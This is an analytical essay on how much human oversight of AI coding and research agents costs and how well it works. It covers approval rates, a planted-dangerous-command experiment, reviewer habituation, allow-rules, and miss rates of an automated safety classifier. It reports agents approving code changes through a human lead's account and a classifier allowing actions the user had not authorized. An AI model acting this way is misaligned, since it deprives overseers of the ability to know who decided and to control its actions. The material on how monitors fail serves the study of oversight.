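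Fixed workflows handle novel tasks worst, because a new kind of task has no workflow and an unusual task of a familiar kind becomes an exception. Plan review works better because a person considers each task afresh, but this takes longer than recognizing a familiar plan. At ten minutes per plan instead of three, reviewing 1,000 plans takes 167 hours instead of 50. Auditors also take longer, because they have no earlier answers to compare with.

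When results are hard to check, the time needed for audits grows most. If establishing the right answer takes two hours instead of ten minutes, auditing 300 results takes 600 hours instead of 50. Workflow designers also need cases with known answers, and preparing 50 of them would take 100 hours. Reading a plan still takes three minutes, but the reviewer rarely finds out whether the approved plans led to right answers, and so gets little practice in recognizing bad ones.

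### Human effort per decision

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model of how human effort grows with the size of a task. The model treats a task as *E* small decisions. A share ν (the Greek letter nu) of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. Human effort *H* has four parts:

- specification, or telling the agent what to do (ν × *E*)
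- verification, or checking its output (*c*ᵥ × *E*)
- correction of its errors (*c*꜀ × *E*)
- decomposition, or dividing the task into pieces an agent can handle (*c*_d × *E*)

Adding them up gives *H* = (ν + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*_d) × *E*. A better agent lowers the numbers in the brackets, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort. Effort stops growing with the task only if all four numbers are zero. Liang compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which adding processors can't speed up the part of a program that has to run in sequence.

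The model rests on five assumptions, and Liang considers what would happen if each were false.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One instruction can settle many decisions, so specification takes less effort |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant | Partly predictable decisions soften the contrast, but effort still grows with the task |
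| Verification means inspecting output in proportion to its size | Tests or formal proofs can make verification almost free |
| People know what they want at the start | They have to stay involved to react to what they see |
| The agent does not learn during the task | The novel share can shrink as the work goes on |

Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth is "assumed into the model" and calls the sum of the four terms "essentially bookkeeping". The paper also includes a simulation of tasks with 10 to 5,000 decisions, in which specifying a novel decision took one unit of effort and correcting an error took two. The table's totals come from the simulation, and the split between the parts follows from its settings.

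| Agent | Novel decisions | Specification | Verification | Correction | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Basic | 30% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Basic | 80% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 |
| More capable | 30% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The more capable agent got 70% of novel decisions right instead of 30%, made fewer routine errors and caught 80% of its own mistakes. This cut human effort by more than half, from 0.84 to 0.36 per decision. The scaling exponent, which is 1 when effort grows in proportion to task length, stayed between 0.999 and 1.004 for all four settings. This result was built into the simulation, because the expected effort per decision did not depend on task length.

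Almost all of the saving came from correction. Specification effort stayed at 0.30 because both agents faced the same share of novel decisions, although a more capable agent might also be better at guessing what people want. In another run, Liang varied how often the agent could infer the person's intent. Effort per decision fell from 1.05 when the agent could never infer it to 0.06 when it could do so 99% of the time. Total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task, but this may matter little to a supervisor who does about a seventeenth of the work. The simulation leaves out the effort of decomposition, so it can't show whether it matters who divides the task.

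Liang cites a randomized trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use early 2025 AI tools. In the model's terms, the tasks contained many decisions that were novel to the AI. That may be right, but as Liang describes it, the trial compared work with and without AI and did not measure novelty or test how effort grows with the size of a task.

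### When one decision settles many

With a good plan, the assumption that decisions are independent can fail. In the example of the review and its unregistered trials, the reviewer changes one step so that it also removes trials registered after they began. That edit of a few words settles 60 decisions if the review contains 60 trials, and 600 if it contains 600.

One of Liang's two answers to this is that a hierarchy of decisions reduces specification by a constant factor, leaving it close to proportional to the task, at *E*^(1 − ε) for some small ε. A constant-factor reduction and growth at *E*^(1 − ε) are different claims. With a constant factor, a task ten times as large still takes ten times the effort. If effort grows as *E*^0.8, for example, that task takes only about 6.3 times the effort, and a task 100 times as large takes about 40 times. The model's main result rules out this kind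 of intermediate growth, but Liang accepts that hierarchical tasks could produce it. The paper has no data on how large ε is.

The more persuasive answer is that people often discover what they want only when they see what the agent has done. Liang imagines asking an agent to spend $10,000 building an app that will bring in $100,000 a year. The request is short and the revenue is easy to check, but the owner may then object to an app that is legally gray or that collapses in the sixth month. Each objection adds to the specification. Similarly, a reviewer who has excluded trials registered late may still have to decide whether to exclude a trial registered one day late, or one whose registry doesn't list dates.

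A larger review will probably raise more of these questions, but I doubt that their number grows in proportion to the number of trials. Once someone has ruled on a trial registered a day late, the next such trial needs no new decision. Liang grants that if the chance of a novel decision falls as 1/*t*, where *t* counts the decisions so far, the specification needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. On that pattern, 100 decisions would need about 5 rulings and 10,000 would need about 10. Liang treats this as a distant prospect because current agents do not update their weights during a task. But a person can record rulings like these by adding a line to the plan, which the agent reads with the rest of its instructions.

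A plan can greatly reduce the work of specifying a task. It reduces the work of verification less, because even when a rule is clear, someone still has to check that the agent applied it correctly to all 600 trials. Liang assumes that any meaningful check covers at least a fixed fraction of the output. This is too pessimistic for many similar decisions, since the size of the random sample an auditor needs hardly depends on the total number of decisions. The assumption is more reasonable for one long task with different decisions, where a sample could easily miss the one that matters most.

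The paper also considers how easily a machine can check the output, on a scale *v* from 0 to 1. Its formula for effort per decision is ν × (1 − 0.8*v*) + 0.05 × (1 − *v*) + 0.02, with coefficients that Liang chose for illustration. Putting in a low and a high value for novelty gives these results:

| Share of novel decisions | No automatic check | Fully automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.04 |
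| 80% | 0.87 | 0.18 |

On these numbers, a routine report that a person has to read takes about as much effort per decision as a very novel algorithm with a complete set of tests. According to the text, automatic checks leave specification unchanged, because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one, but in the formula they reduce the novelty term by up to 80%. The formula seems closer to practice, since an agent with good tests can, without asking anyone, try answers until one passes.

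### How often to check a long run

People can also check an agent's work partway through. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *k* steps in a row all succeed is *p*^*k*, so an agent that is 99% reliable per step has only a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To keep the chance of success between checks at *R* or better, a person has to check after at most

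*k* = ln *R* / ln *p*

steps, rounded down. For *R* = 80%, this gives the following intervals:

| Reliability per step | Steps between checks | Checks in a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 500 |
| 95% | 4 | 250 |
| 99% | 22 | about 45 |
| 99.9% | 223 | about 4 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | none before the end |

If an agent's reliability is fixed, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the task. At 99% reliability, a task of 10,000 steps needs about 455 checks. This supports Liang's main claim.

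Liang also writes that as agents improve, the frequency of checks "decreases only logarithmically with capability". The table shows a much faster fall. Going from 99% to 99.9% cuts the number of checks by a factor of ten, as does going from 99.9% to 99.99%. For *p* close to 1, ln *p* is close to −(1 − *p*), so the interval between checks is roughly 0.22 / (1 − *p*), which is inversely proportional to the error rate.

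Liang expects slow progress because each additional "nine" of reliability takes about the same engineering effort. If so, each equal amount of engineering cuts the checks tenfold, and the engineering needed grows with the logarithm of the reduction in checks, which is the reverse of the paper's claim. Liang also models errors as random drift away from the intended path. In that model, halving the typical error per step lets a person wait four times as long between checks. The logarithmic claim might hold for some other measure of capability, such as the computing power used in training, but Liang doesn't give one.

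Fewer checks do not necessarily take less time. Each check covers 22 steps when there are 45 checks, and 223 steps when there are 4. A person who spends 30 seconds reading each step needs a little over eight hours for the whole task either way. The more reliable agent interrupts the person less often and leaves fewer errors to correct, on average one instead of ten. It saves reading time only if the person can check a long stretch of work without reading it, for example by looking at the final state of a database instead of every command that changed it.

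The number of checks also depends on the target. At 80%, one segment in five contains an error when a person checks it. Raising the target to 95% for an agent with 99% per-step reliability means checking every 5 steps, or 200 times in a 1,000-step task. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, most systems ran for fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. This would fit an 80% target and a per-step reliability of up to about 98%, though teams may stop their agents for other reasons.

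Real errors are also less independent than the formula assumes. An agent that has misunderstood the goal may go wrong at every step, which a plan review could prevent. If an agent notices its own mistakes, it needs fewer checks than the formula implies.

### A book in two hundred pieces

In an early experiment at OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided the long task of summarizing a novel into pieces that people could judge quickly. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* describes how they trained versions of GPT-3 to do this. A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, combined those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level, with a few more above those.

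To train a model to summarize books, OpenAI had people write example summaries and compare pairs of the model's summaries. They needed about 2.5 minutes to read a single passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took over an hour more. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) lists this time difference as an advantage of decomposition, which splits a book into passages, along with the ability to trace an event in the final summary back to the original text.

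Individual judgments don get much harder as books get longer, but a book twice as long has about twice as many passages to judge. By Wu and colleagues' figures, making one comparison for each of 200 passages would take about 13 hours, roughly as long as reading the book and writing a summary. Decomposition therefore saves little time if someone checks every passage.

The researchers saved time by checking only some of the pieces. In one version, people gave feedback only on the opening section of each book, which contained 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them. The resulting model summarized whole books about as well as one trained on feedback from all parts of the tree. The researchers used this feedback to train the model, not to approve particular summaries for use. Still, the result shows that human effort need not grow with the length of the task when the pieces are alike.

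People judging individual steps also missed some errors. They checked each summary only against the text the model had received, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. A faithful summary of an incorrect one could therefore still get a good score. Ratings for complete book summaries were well below those for individual steps, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulated from one level to the next. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people.

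In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Mystery novels are harder, because a detail in the second chapter may not matter until the last. A model that can read the whole book at once may avoid some of these mistakes, but a person who judges one passage for four minutes could still miss them. Consulting the rest of the book would make each judgment slower.

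Wu and colleagues leave open which tasks people can divide without losing something important. Their fixed decomposition was easy to write because every piece was the same kind of task. Although the work was long, its structure had little novelty, yet the decomposition still failed where distant parts of a book depended on each other.

### When checking costs more than a company will pay

Some results are hard to check because the truth takes a long time to emerge. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI is making work cheap to do while human time and experience still limit how much of it people can check. They expect companies to respond by using more and more work that nobody has verified. Their formula for the cost of checking is:

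cost to verify = wage × feedback latency / experience

Feedback latency, the time until the outcome is known, ranges from milliseconds for an error in a computer program to years for a startup investment. If it rises from a day to a year, the cost to verify rises 365-fold, even if the expert spends the same ten minutes reading. Catalini and colleagues defend this by saying that a company pays the expert to be responsible for the outcome until it is known. The resulting cost makes sense as the price of a guarantee, but it is a poor measure of oversight effort because waiting takes no working time.

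In the model, a company uses an agent when this costs less than a worker's wage. It verifies the result only when doing so costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". If the company keeps the profit while other people bear most of the harm, it gains more by using the agent's work unchecked than by having a worker do the task or leaving it undone. A company that bears none of the harm spends nothing on verification.

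Liability changes this by making errors expensive for the company. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect expert reviewers to find work in healthcare, financial services and defense, where failures cost companies money. They expect companies to do without expert reviewers where harm is spread thinly or enforcement is weak. Even companies that hire experts will have to ration their time and check only samples of the work.

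The theory depends on several assumptions:

- Wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power come from outside the model, which doesn't explain how they respond to each other.
- Experience fades without practice, and people get less routine practice as agents take over the work.
- Agent work that nobody has verified adds nothing to useful output.

Much of the result depends on the assumption about experience. If people lose half of their routine work and get no other practice, their experience eventually halves, and at a constant wage every check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues also consider the case where pay rises faster than experience. If pay grows as experience to the power 1.5, a reviewer with twice the experience works twice as fast for 2.8 times the pay, so each check costs 41% more. Losing experienced reviewers would then make verification cheaper. The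 two versions can't both describe the same labor market, and the paper has no wage data to decide between them.

The assumption that unverified work is worthless is too strong. At the customer support company whose volume of code changes tripled, more of them went without human review, but the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. Catalini and colleagues would hesitate to count the company's automated reviews as verification, because an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. The argument about incentives does not require unverified work to be worthless. A company can have good reason to skip checks even when most of the unchecked work is fine, and that may be the more common situation.

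Catalini and colleagues also suggest that an experienced person can sometimes judge how a slow task will turn out without waiting for the result. An expert reviewing the twenty-year forecast about a treatment would have to judge the method, either from the plan before the agent starts or from the trace afterward. Both reviews take expert time, and nobody can check the expert's judgment against the outcome for twenty years.

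## Whether reviewers still catch errors under load

Counting only hours can make a careless reviewer look efficient. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are faulty, and two reviewers each check all 1,000 at three minutes per plan, which takes 50 hours. The first catches 80% of the faulty plans, or 40, and the second catches 20%, or 10. If the second reviewer starts skimming and finishes in 25 hours, a manager who looks only at hours will see an improvement.

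### Approvals and rejections in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement from August, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high approval rate means many users approve by reflex. It sees the higher rejection rate for plans as a sign that people review some requests more carefully than others.

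A high rejection rate doesn't prove that users review plans carefully, because it doesn't measure how many faulty plans they catch. If 20 of 100 plans are faulty and users reject 39, they may have rejected all 20 faulty plans and 19 good ones, or 39 good plans and none of the faulty ones. Similarly, users who approve 97% of commands would be making no mistakes if the 3% they refused were exactly the dangerous ones.

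According to the product's documentation, Anthropic's *permission modes*, a user can approve a plan or answer "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change. Users may give that answer because they found a mistake, thought of an extra feature or changed their mind about the goal. They can also correct the plan in a text editor before approving it, so some approved plans may have contained mistakes that a person fixed. And people often see a plan because they switched on plan mode, which suggests they already wanted to read one.

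I think the 39% shows that many users read enough of a plan to form an opinion about it, but it doesn't measure whether they caught the bad plans. Participants in He and colleagues' plan-editing study often changed plans that were already right.

Users may also push back on plans more often because plans contain more information than other approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and files, uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 cases. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt for longer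 would not help, because the user would have to open the script to see that code.

Better displays may save reviewers time without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

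Developers who review an agent's code carefully may pay less attention to the actions they approve. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to do this, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show how many dangerous actions developers approved.

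### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's announcement also describes an experiment that measured detection directly. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

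Only 143 testers refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Tiredness explains only a small part of these misses. If all the testers had done as well as those early in a session, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, and about 874 would still have approved it. Most testers probably weren't reading closely even when fresh. The fall to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue either. Anthropic doesn't say how it timed the dangerous prompt, and testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more people who never read the prompts.

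The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a production database. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result while replacing these prompts with an automated classifier, so a low human score supported the change. I trust the general finding that people miss most of these commands more than the exact percentage.

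The experiment tested permission prompts, so it provides little evidence about how someone reads a single plan for their own project. It may be more relevant to the team with the stack of papers, whose reviewer would read a thousand nearly identical plans in a row.

### The price of a caught error

The cost of catching one error depends on the time per review, the share of items that are dangerous and the detection rate:

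hours per catch = hours per review / (share dangerous × detection rate)

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 permission prompts, of which 50 are dangerous. The detection rates in the first two columns below come from Anthropic's experiment. The 80% in the last column and all the times are invented.

| | Quick review | Quick review, late in a session | Careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per prompt | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
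| Detection rate | 13.6% | 5% | 80% |
| Total time | 28 hours | 28 hours | 167 hours |
| Dangerous commands caught | 7 | 2 or 3 | 40 |
| Dangerous commands missed | 43 | 47 or 48 | 10 |
| Hours per catch | 4.1 | 11.1 | 4.2 |

Quick and careful review take almost the same time per dangerous command caught, but quick review misses 43 dangerous commands and careful review misses 10. Careful review takes 139 more hours and catches 33 more commands, so it is worth the time if a missed command does more than about 4.2 hours' worth of damage, as deleting a production database would but overwriting a scratch file would not.

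This depends on whether a minute of attention raises detection to 80%. If detection rose only to 40%, each catch would take 8.3 hours. Each catch also takes more reviewer time as agents improve. If 5 of the 10,000 commands were dangerous instead of 50, each catch by quick review would take 41 hours, even if the reviewer were just as alert.

One response is to ask people about fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, from a model rather than a study of human reviewers, that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session and, as in the testers' figures, its reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If dangerous actions are spread evenly, asking about all 100 catches only 11% of them. Asking about just the 20 riskiest takes a fifth of the reviewer's time and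 catches more, though still only about 15%, provided those 20 include 90% of the dangerous actions.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Many Claude Code users have stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

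Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users change how they oversee Claude. They let it work and step in when something goes wrong, which takes fewer decisions than approving every command and might leave more attention for the important ones. That is plausible, but several other things could produce the same figures. Users who approve each action can stop Claude by refusing the next one, but once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt. As Anthropic notes, experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input, and the default settings at the time started everyone on manual approval.

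The experienced group is also unusual and may have worked differently from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, as well as from growing trust.

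Like rejections, interruptions are a poor count of caught errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Claude itself classified these reasons. Nobody counted the errors that users let through, so the study can't show whether users catch more errors by watching than they did by approving.

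People seem to be less involved when an agent's task is more complex. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

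### Looking without finding

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took shortcuts when reviewing finished work. Some read the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others accepted code once it passed its tests, and one argued that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests were guaranteed. Many skimmed, for instance by checking whether any function names or inputs looked out of place.

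Developers tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That review may have taken hours, but someone who barely knows Go will miss many of its pitfalls.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because agents produce more than anyone can read, though some developers did read every line of important code. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

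*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on people's trust in passing tests. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a silent defect, such as a billing function that ignored refunds. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

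Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required checks, but often in ways poorly suited to finding the defect. When refunds were missing, for instance, rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its code would not necessarily reveal the problem, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases but did not understand what it meant in five of them.

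They also had little idea when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time came after the catch, because anyone who found a defect then had to fix it, so the difference does not by itself show that careful review catches more defects.

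Detection rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions did. They performed about as many extra checks as before but aimed them better. A recent failure may also help for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence at most. If the pattern holds up, reviewers will be least alert when an agent is usually right. Four of the six tasks in this study contained a defect, which gave participants much more reason for suspicion than a reviewer has when an agent fails once in a thousand tasks.

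### What a recorded approval contains

Organizations rarely watch reviewers this closely. They have approval records, which are hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents in public repositories, with 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. In the same repositories, approval of pull requests written by people fell over the period.

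Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely as before. I don't find this convincing. A reviewer who finds fewer problems will approve more and comment less, whether the code has improved or the reviewer has stopped looking. The agents' makers updated them during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They found similar shifts across three of the agents, so an improvement in only one is unlikely to be the cause, but all three may have improved.

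An approval doesn't always show that a person made the decision. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit analysis software. Manji leads its three-person engineering team and was preparing for a security audit that required the company to show how it approves changes. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main version of the product had to pass an automatic test and get approval from an account other than its author's.

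All 263 changes merged over the next two weeks met this rule, but for 71 of them the only approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. Manji had made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which, so neither the company nor an auditor can now find out who made each decision.

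The other 192 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts, and Manji asked them what they had read. One usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff lists the changed lines). This engineer had agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided. A person who checks only an agent's findings may miss what the agent missed. The engineer also described approving an unchanged diff again after a routine update as "close to zero effort", so the number of approvals overstates how often anyone read new code.

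The same engineer noticed a misleading figure and approved two changes on the condition that someone fix it. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the product without the fix.

Both engineers said that reviews were most useful when reviewers tested a change against something outside the diff. One of them ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automatic system had reported a pass. The study covered only two respondents at one startup, and they were answering their own manager, so it can't show how common any of this is. It does show that a team can have a complete set of approvals without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch.

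### Planting errors

A team can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the work, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends doing this with an agent's output to test whether the user notices.

Suppose a colleague changes 40 correct placebo answers to wrong ones before an audit. If the auditors catch 24 of them, their detection rate is about 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. If they also find 12 real errors, the audited papers probably contained about 20, of which the auditors missed about 8. The detection rate also matters when auditors find no errors in a sample of 300. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 1% if they catch every error, but about 1.7% if they catch 60%.

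The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones, and nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of, such as the overlooked sham surgery. Someone also has to remove the planted errors afterward. In the running example, auditing 40 altered answers takes just under seven hours. Telling auditors promptly what they missed may make up for some of that time, since the programmers in the silent-defect experiment checked more effectively after seeing their first results.

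## Turning repeated reviews into standing rules and automated checks

Someone who has approved the same kind of plan fifty times could write down what they decided instead of reading the next fifty. An approved plan can become a fixed workflow, a run of approvals can become a permission, and the errors found in an audit can become test cases for an automated check. Each change reduces the hours people spend on individual tasks but creates other work, which is easier to neglect because no task is held up until it is done.

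### Saving a plan that worked

In Magentic-UI, a user can save a plan after a task ends. A language model reads the whole trace, including anything the user said during the task, and writes a list of steps. The plan goes into a gallery where the user can inspect it, edit it or run it again. Mozannar and colleagues intend this for repetitive tasks, such as booking a seat on the next day's shuttle to work.

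The saved plan may be better than the one the user first approved, because it can include corrections made during the run, but nobody has approved the new version yet. If the reviewer of the unregistered trials told the agent to keep one late trial because its registry date was a typing error, the model might turn this into a step that keeps every late trial. Reading the saved plan once takes a few minutes and would keep the mistake out of every later run.

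A user can also attach a saved plan to a different task, for example to get a report on a new research topic in the same format as the last one. If the user turns on automatic retrieval, the system searches for stored plans on similar topics, uses a language model to filter them for relevance, and keeps at most one. The lead agent uses that plan as a hint when drafting a new one, which the user still has to accept.

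A model first checks whether a saved plan fits the new task, and then a person checks too. The person's check should be quicker than a full review. If 900 of 1,000 plans closely follow saved ones, and confirming the fit takes 30 seconds instead of three minutes, total review time falls from 50 hours to 12.5. But a familiar plan is also easy to approve without careful reading, so the reviewer has to use those 30 seconds to check what is different about the new task.

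Wei, Wang and Shi (2026), in *WorkflowGen*, propose leaving the person out of this step. Their system compares the wording of a new request with past requests and gives the closest match a similarity score, which decides what happens next:

| Similarity to a past request | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | Runs the stored workflow unchanged |
| 0.6 to 0.99 | Keeps the structure and rewrites only the variable parts, such as names and dates |
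| 0.6 or below | Plans from scratch |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.9 as the threshold for direct reuse, which would let through many more approximate matches.) If a stored workflow fails or the user reports an error, the system tries the next row down. But a badly matched workflow can finish without an error, and then the system won't try the next row unless the user reports a problem. For example, "Remove the trials registered before they began" and "remove the trials registered after they began" differ by one word but are opposite requests. If a similarity score treated them as the same, nobody would check the fit until someone noticed that the results were wrong.

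Wei and colleagues estimate that reusing workflows cuts token consumption by over 40% compared with planning every time, but they have not yet run quantitative experiments, so WorkflowGen is best read as a design. It stores some details that could help determine whether a workflow fits a new task, such as the data sources and time range that each workflow used, but the routing rule doesn't use them. A team could have a program compare those details before reusing a workflow, though somebody would have to decide which ones matter.

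### Permissions that outlast the decision

People can save effort by reducing the number of permission prompts they have to answer. In Claude Code, they can write allow-rules, which let every command of a certain form run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Users started 25% of interactive sessions with permission prompts switched off.

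Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind permits almost as much as the first, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. It's unclear from the announcement whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly every rule-writer had a broad rule. If they are shares of rule-writers, about half did.

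Unlike a saved plan, a broad allow-rule saves effort by removing oversight, since neither a person nor a program checks the next command. The user has typically seen some harmless commands and then approved others they haven't seen. The temptation is understandable, because a hundred prompts a day take 17 minutes at ten seconds each. The loss of protection may be smaller than it looks, given how few dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused.

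A narrow rule, by contrast, covers many actions with much the same small effect, so allowing a code formatter to run takes only one decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends extending an agent's authority in this way, one class of action at a time. The team records every proposal in the class, including those it rejected or changed, and what happened afterward. The record applies only to that class, so hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that the agent can safely replace login credentials.

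A reviewer's corrections matter as much as their approvals. A reviewer might approve every database query, but only after correcting which customer it applies to. The approval rate would be 100%, yet removing the reviewer would let all those errors through. Jarmak permanently requires human approval for some actions, such as deleting a branch of code, however good the record. When failures are rare and serious, a team may never see enough cases to justify removing that approval.

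How good the record has to be is an open question. Jarmak cites one practitioner's proposed threshold of about 95% approvals without changes, which no measurements support. Keeping the record takes time, while writing an allow-rule takes a few seconds. I suspect this explains much of the difference between the advice and what users do.

### A check that reads every action

An automated check can apply a written policy to actions that people no longer look at. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes one that replaces most permission prompts. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project, where the user can review the changes through version control. It keeps narrow allow-rules but disables broad ones. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a language model instructed to allow or block each one.

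The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow or block each action, and blocks unclear cases. The second reasons through the actions the first would block and may allow them, so only a small share of actions go through the slower reasoning.

Anthropic wrote the part of the policy that explains how to work out what a command does and what the user has authorized. Users can edit three other parts, which list the places they trust, the actions to block and the exceptions. The default version has more than twenty rules that block actions such as irreversibly destroying data or skipping review on shared systems.

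Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, on real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and on artificial attempts to send data outside.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

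The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked for a code change to be cleaned up, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the change's history.

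The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so this test can't measure how often the classifier misses any kind of overreach that people tend not to notice.

In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers, or 89%. The six-point difference from March's 83% doesn't measure how much the classifier improved, because the two figures come from different kinds of actions. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, while the 52 real actions often looked like reasonable steps toward the user's goal, and whether they were acceptable depended on what the user had said. Anthropic had also changed the classifier in the meantime.

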